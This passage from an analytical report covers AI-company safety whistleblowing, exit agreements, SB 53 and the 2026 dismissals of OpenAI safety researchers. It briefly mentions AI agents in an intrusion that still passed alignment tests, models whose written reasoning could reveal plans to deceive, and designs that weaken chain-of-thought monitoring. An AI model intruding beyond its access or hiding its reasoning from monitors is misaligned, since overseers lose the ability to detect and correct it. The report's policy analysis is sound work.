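The decisions of 27 June and 7 July resemble those about the shuttle's seals because staff dealt with the immediate fault and carried on. One employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while". But these events took place over two months rather than years, and some of the staff seem to have missed the meaning of what they saw, whereas NASA staff studied the danger and learned to accept it. It is also unclear whether anyone told the board's safety committee. The timeline does not establish that the tests continued because of competition.

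Unlike the earlier signs, the breach led OpenAI to put more resources into safety research in the strict sense. Axios reports that in August the company said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

A researcher whose warning has no effect inside the company can take it outside. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by not signing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

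In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. That summer, Anthropic found similar terms in some of its own severance agreements and began removing them. Both companies still have confidentiality agreements, so a former employee may be free to call a launch reckless but not to reveal the test results that would prove it.

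In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff for making confidential information about risks public if that process did not exist or failed. Companies can reasonably object that an employee might misjudge a danger or publish details that help attackers. The employees partly answered this objection by treating publication as a last resort and accepting that companies need to protect trade secrets.

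The signatories also pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, the law at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, partly closed that gap. It protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has violated the law itself. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Sayidali and colleagues stress that hardly anyone can prove retaliation, and this rule helps with that difficulty.

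Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. This creates the second route to the top that is needed when a warning gets softened, although a quarterly report may come too late for a launch three weeks away.

The law has large gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final version covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team or an outside contractor may not be covered. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold would have excluded an OpenAI reviewer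 who wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

SB 53 may not cover some broken promises either. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California and EU law, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI 2026). Not For Private Gain says the legal version leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging safeguards. If so, an employee who revealed that executives had bypassed the group might be reporting a breach of company policy but not of SB 53, unless OpenAI had also misled the public.

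The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, and protection against retaliation is scheduled to follow in August 2026. In Congress, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by covering a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no illegal act caused the danger.

| Law | Whom it protects | Concerns it covers | What it leaves out |
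|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Contractors, most other staff, and smaller harms |
| EU rules | People who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that the act permits |
| Proposed US law | Employees and contractors | Illegal acts, security flaws, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Vague or long-term dangers |

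Under all three, the researcher would be safer reporting that a particular model deceives its testers than complaining that the company spends too little on studying deception. The complaint about spending bears most directly on under-investment, but it describes no specific danger and, unless the company has made a legally binding promise about spending, no breach.

An outside evaluator based at the company could hear such a complaint without anyone having to resign or break a confidentiality agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that also cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers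 "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). How useful the pilot is to a worried researcher will depend on whether staff can speak to the evaluators without a manager's permission, and whether the evaluators can publish a finding that OpenAI disputes.

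## What safety staff say became of their warnings

Most public accounts of what happened to safety warnings come from former employees of the companies they warned. They can report what they saw, such as a refused request or a sudden dismissal, but they usually have to infer why executives acted as they did, and the companies often dispute those inferences.

### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

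Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He had described the team as having about 20 people. Fortune (2024) quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring and alignment.

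Leike knew firsthand how much computing power his team requested and received, and later reporting by Fortune and the New Yorker supports him on this. His claim that products came first is an inference, but a well-informed one, because he had argued with the people who set the priorities. He did not publish the requests that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether executives needed the chips for a launch or thought the proposed experiments were weak.

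Altman and Brockman replied that they did not yet know when their future models would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company. Later that month, OpenAI created a board safety committee to review its procedures within 90 days. Altman, one of the committee's four members, would therefore help to judge the priorities that Leike had criticised. OpenAI made the committee independent later that year.

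Leike then joined Anthropic. The move gave him a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he had made his complaint before he announced it.

### Limits on what researchers could publish

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led the AGI Readiness Team, whose closure Rosie Campbell later described in court. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage objected to increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Brundage also wrote that AI companies do not by default give safety the attention it deserves. He blamed the gap between private and public interests, and the difficulty of proving that a company has kept a safety promise.

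Brundage's argument is close to the economists' case for a common rule, and he had seen one of the companies from inside. But he was writing about the industry in general, and Meyer mentions no project that OpenAI had refused to fund. Brundage also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. OpenAI praised his plans and offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models. He hesitated to accept because this might compromise his independence.

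Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024). He said that researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence had experienced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. A year later, Tom Cunningham raised much the same concern about economic research. Because the three worked on different subjects, their accounts together are stronger evidence that OpenAI restricted publication than any one alone, though they are weaker evidence about how much research it paid for.

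Kokotajlo suspected that others had left because they also thought OpenAI was unprepared for what it was about to build, but acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. Meyer cites sources who said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The Raine family alleges a similar period of one week, though the two claims may have come from the same people.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

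OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around 1 October 2026. All three had worked on safety before joining or, in one case, rejoining the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI.

Tomek Korbak had come from Anthropic to study whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and had investigated why the reasoning of Astra and similar models had become harder to monitor. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had previously led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and she coined the term "pacing"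 for slowing AI development.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and let researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, look at internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The outside researchers published a detailed report in late August but called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

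The table gives the reasons as the three former employees reported them.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the inquiry |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
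| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Wang said she had opened a sensitive email by accident because messages from both accounts appeared in one inbox, and that she had told the executive within minutes.

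The three also denied leaking a story about Astra. On 1 September, The Information had reported on a technique behind the model that worried some people because it might make the model harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

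### Two explanations of the dismissals

Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Wang thought the company was warning others not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. Both were inferring the company's motive. The three directly experienced a sudden dismissal and, by Korbak's account, received almost no explanation.

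On the day the dismissals became public, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published their letter on 8 October, the company added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. It also claimed that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

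OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo by a research leader whom NPR does not name, which it said had gone to staff the day before the three published their letter. The research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and repeated that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

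Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI still had not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. An employer may keep such details private to protect the people involved or to avoid a lawsuit, which could explain why OpenAI said so little in public. It would not explain why, by Korbak's account, the company did not tell him what he had done wrong.

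Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they communicated a great deal with people outside the company. The dispute is over whether they broke a rule, whether any breach deserved dismissal, and whether their safety work influenced the decision. OpenAI could have had a valid reason to discipline them and still have treated them more harshly than it would have treated staff who caused executives less trouble.

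To judge this, outsiders would need to see the messages Korbak and Balesni sent to METR, the rules in force at the time, and how OpenAI treated other employees who had made similar mistakes. None of this is public, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders also cannot check the claim of repeated violations, because OpenAI has not published its investigation.

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about the company's security was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him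 a warning. OpenAI said at the time that his concerns had not led to his departure.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Three such disputes give employees some reason to worry, but each had its own stated cause, and a company with thousands of employees will sometimes have to dismiss people who have also criticised it.

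### What the three wanted OpenAI to do

The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent experts. They counted the Hugging Face investigation and that summer's work with outside evaluators among their proudest achievements. They had a grievance and so had little reason to flatter the company, although praising its earlier openness also made the dismissals look like a sharper change.

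They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what evaluators could see. The first fear proved wrong, because METR joined OpenAI's November pilot. The second may have been partly right, since the pilot appears to give less access than Altman had promised, though OpenAI may have restricted it for other reasons, such as security.

The most important recommendation for safety research from Korbak and his colleagues was about monitoring. If a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, researchers can sometimes catch it planning to deceive them. But a company might find a design that makes a model more capable and its reasoning harder to read. Using that design would give the company an advantage over its rivals while removing a way to detect danger. Korbak's group asked OpenAI and its competitors not to adopt designs that make monitoring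 harder as long as safety depends on monitoring.

OpenAI's managers seem to share this concern. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to prevent such a race, and said he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives. In response to the letter, OpenAI agreed that the whole industry, itself included, had to keep advanced models monitorable.

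Executives do seem to have heard the warning on this subject. They agree with it but do not want to give up a better design while competitors remain free to use it. OpenAI's agreement will be tested only if it has to reject a more capable model that it cannot monitor.

Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons, the way it did so may discourage others from speaking up, because employees who do not know which rule a colleague broke cannot tell how to avoid breaking it. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would help regardless of which account of the dismissals is right.

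### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

His criticism is notable because someone who prepares such reports sees how the company describes its tests to the public. But his verdict of "broken" is hard to assess without knowing which incidents led him to it. OpenAI's pause in August supports its claim that it sometimes slows down, but the pause followed a serious failure, so it doesn't settle whether the company's culture is sound.

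### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

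According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff race because they believe the world is safer if they win. He did not make the usual accusation that they prefer money to safety. If every company believes the world is safer when it wins, the race continues even though nobody in it is indifferent to the danger. Better warnings would be unlikely to correct this, since the people who hear them already agree that the danger is real.

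Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, confirmed that people there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

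The main weakness of testimony from former employees is that they may want to justify resigning. Hubinger and Marks had not resigned, and they were criticising their employer's prospects shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic appears to have tolerated this, which is also evidence that its staff can speak openly. But Hubinger and Marks did not say that executives had ignored a particular warning or refused to fund a project. Having no plan for a hard scientific problem may reflect a lack of ideas as much as a lack of money.

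If Marks's remark about seniority is accurate, it counts against the idea that executives under-invest because they don't take the danger seriously. It fits better with the claim that competition stops them from acting on their beliefs. Nolan reports that executives from both companies see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. She adds that when they don't, the consequences can be more severe.

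### Testimony to the New York City Council

On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon appeared voluntarily, while the council subpoenaed two other former employees, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

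Coxon's most useful evidence was about his own work. By the time he left Anthropic, he was trying to automate his job. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A company in a hurry might well save time this way, but he gave no figures for how often this had caused problems.

Kokotajlo told the council that companies are poor at noticing when a model is misaligned and will probably get worse at it. He pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he spoke about the incident as a well-informed outsider, relying on what the company had since disclosed.

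### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". Before Google signed, he sent 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to two senior policy executives. Turner testified that the executives never finished evaluating the proposal and that Google signed the contract in the meantime.

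Turner's warning, unlike many others, reached the top of the company, but it then stalled. He knows what he sent and when Google signed, but he may not know why the evaluation took so long. The executives might have been busy, thought the terms unworkable, or known that the decision was not theirs to make. Competition could have played a part, since Anthropic had already lost government business by refusing to drop similar restrictions, and a rival that accepted the government's terms stood to gain. Turner's warning, like Anthropic's dispute with the government, concerned how a customer may use a model, not how the company funds safety research.

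The fullest accounts by former Meta staff come from Jason Sattizahn, Cayce Savage and Arturo Béjar, who described harm to children on the company's social media and virtual-reality products. Comparable public accounts from xAI are harder to find. Its safety team is reportedly so small that few people there could give one, however xAI treats their warnings. OpenAI has many more people who could resign over safety and explain why. Counting public resignations would therefore make a company look worse for having employed safety researchers.

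### The letter on pacing

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which they signed as individuals. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow frontier development.

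The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), and to more than 1,300 by September. Korbak and his colleagues counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

The statement directly supports the claim about competition. Its signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They work in the industry and can observe some of this pressure, though a researcher may know little about how executives weigh it against other considerations. They did not claim that their employers spend too little on safety research or ignore warnings. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one.

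It is also hard to tell how widely other staff share the signatories' view. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees in July, the 394 signatories would be about 8% of them. The rest might have disagreed, hesitated to sign in public, or never seen the letter. Because Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan signed, the letter is good evidence that concern about the race extends to people near the top of the companies. Signing took little courage after they had done so, which makes the letter poor evidence of dissent within the companies.

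Some signatories wanted companies to do more by themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Even if companies need a common rule, that does not excuse them from taking steps they could take without one.

### What surveys have asked

A survey can reach people who would never resign or sign a letter. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied, about 17% of those it contacted. The median estimate of the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause.

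The survey's low response rate could have biased the results if people who worry about AI were more willing to answer. Most of the researchers also did not work on safety at a frontier company. Both this survey and the larger 2024 survey of AI researchers show that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond those companies' critics. Neither survey included a question about whether the researchers' own employers had ignored a warning or spent too little on safety.

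There appears to be no public survey that could show what became of safety staff's warnings. Such a survey would need to reach a representative sample of staff at each company, including people outside the safety teams, and guarantee that employers could not identify them. It could ask whether employees had raised a concern in the past year that could have delayed a project, what happened next, and whether anyone explained the decision. Those questions would be more useful than asking whether the company "takes safety seriously", which would mostly measure loyalty. An outside evaluator with access to staff could run the survey every year.

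### How far to trust people who leave

Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 serious warnings in a year. The first company acts on 90 of them, and the second acts on only 30. Staff at the first company feel free to talk, so they complain publicly about five of the 10 warnings it didn't act on. Staff at the second are afraid, so they complain publicly about only five of 70. Outsiders would hear five complaints about each company and nothing about the warnings that worked, so they might conclude that the two were equally careless.

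Money can bias testimony in either direction. A former employee who still holds shares may lose money if a warning frightens investors. Speaking out is more credible when it is costly, as it was for Kokotajlo when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who joins or founds a competitor may gain from damaging a former employer. Leike joined Anthropic, as Schulman did at first, while Brundage planned to work independently. Because their interests differed after they left, commercial rivalry is less likely to explain all the criticism of OpenAI.

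The former employees are most reliable about events they took part in. Other sources support Leike's account of his team's computing power, and several people have described limits on publishing. Their explanations of the companies' motives are less reliable, because commercial pressure, honest disagreement about the danger, and poor management can all lead a company to refuse the same request. Researchers may also overestimate the importance of their own projects, as people in most professions do.

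Leike, Brundage and Coxon blamed products, private incentives or the race, and none of them is known to have blamed the fear of lawsuits. This is some evidence that competition matters more to safety staff than litigation does, but a researcher whose project was cancelled on a lawyer's advice might not know why, and attorney-client privilege could prevent one who did know from saying so.

Some insiders say that companies do listen. Zico Kolter, for example, testified about delays his committee had requested. These insiders may be as unrepresentative as those who left, since people content with a company are more likely to stay. But an account of a specific delay deserves as much weight as one of a specific refusal.

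### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October 2026, the day Korbak and his colleagues published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The three dismissed researchers instead urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". In 2024, Brundage had also advised people that OpenAI was still worth joining if they took seriously how their conduct would shape its culture. Hubinger and Marks, who share much of Bengio's concern about the danger, were still at Anthropic when they agreed with Coxon.

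The effect of leaving depends partly on the person's job. A company may slow down slightly if it loses someone like Coxon, who worked on training models. If it loses someone like Korbak and cannot find an equally good replacement, it may go just as fast and know less about the dangers. If staff heeded a call for everyone who cares about safety to leave, the company could also lose the people most likely to raise a warning or cooperate with outside evaluators.

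The main argument against staying is that it helps the company. Researchers known for caution make it easier for the company to recruit others and reassure customers and regulators, even if executives seldom take their advice. Their safety work may also make a dangerous model commercially usable sooner. An employee who has seen executives reject several well-supported warnings has less reason to expect them to heed the next one.

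A single resignation rarely gives executives a strong reason to change course, because they can usually hire someone else. A threat by many employees to quit at once gives them a stronger one, as when a staff revolt brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. Safety staff are a much smaller group, but losing the 394 people at OpenAI who signed the pacing letter would hurt the company. The signers have not publicly said they would quit unless OpenAI adopts a particular safety measure or budget.
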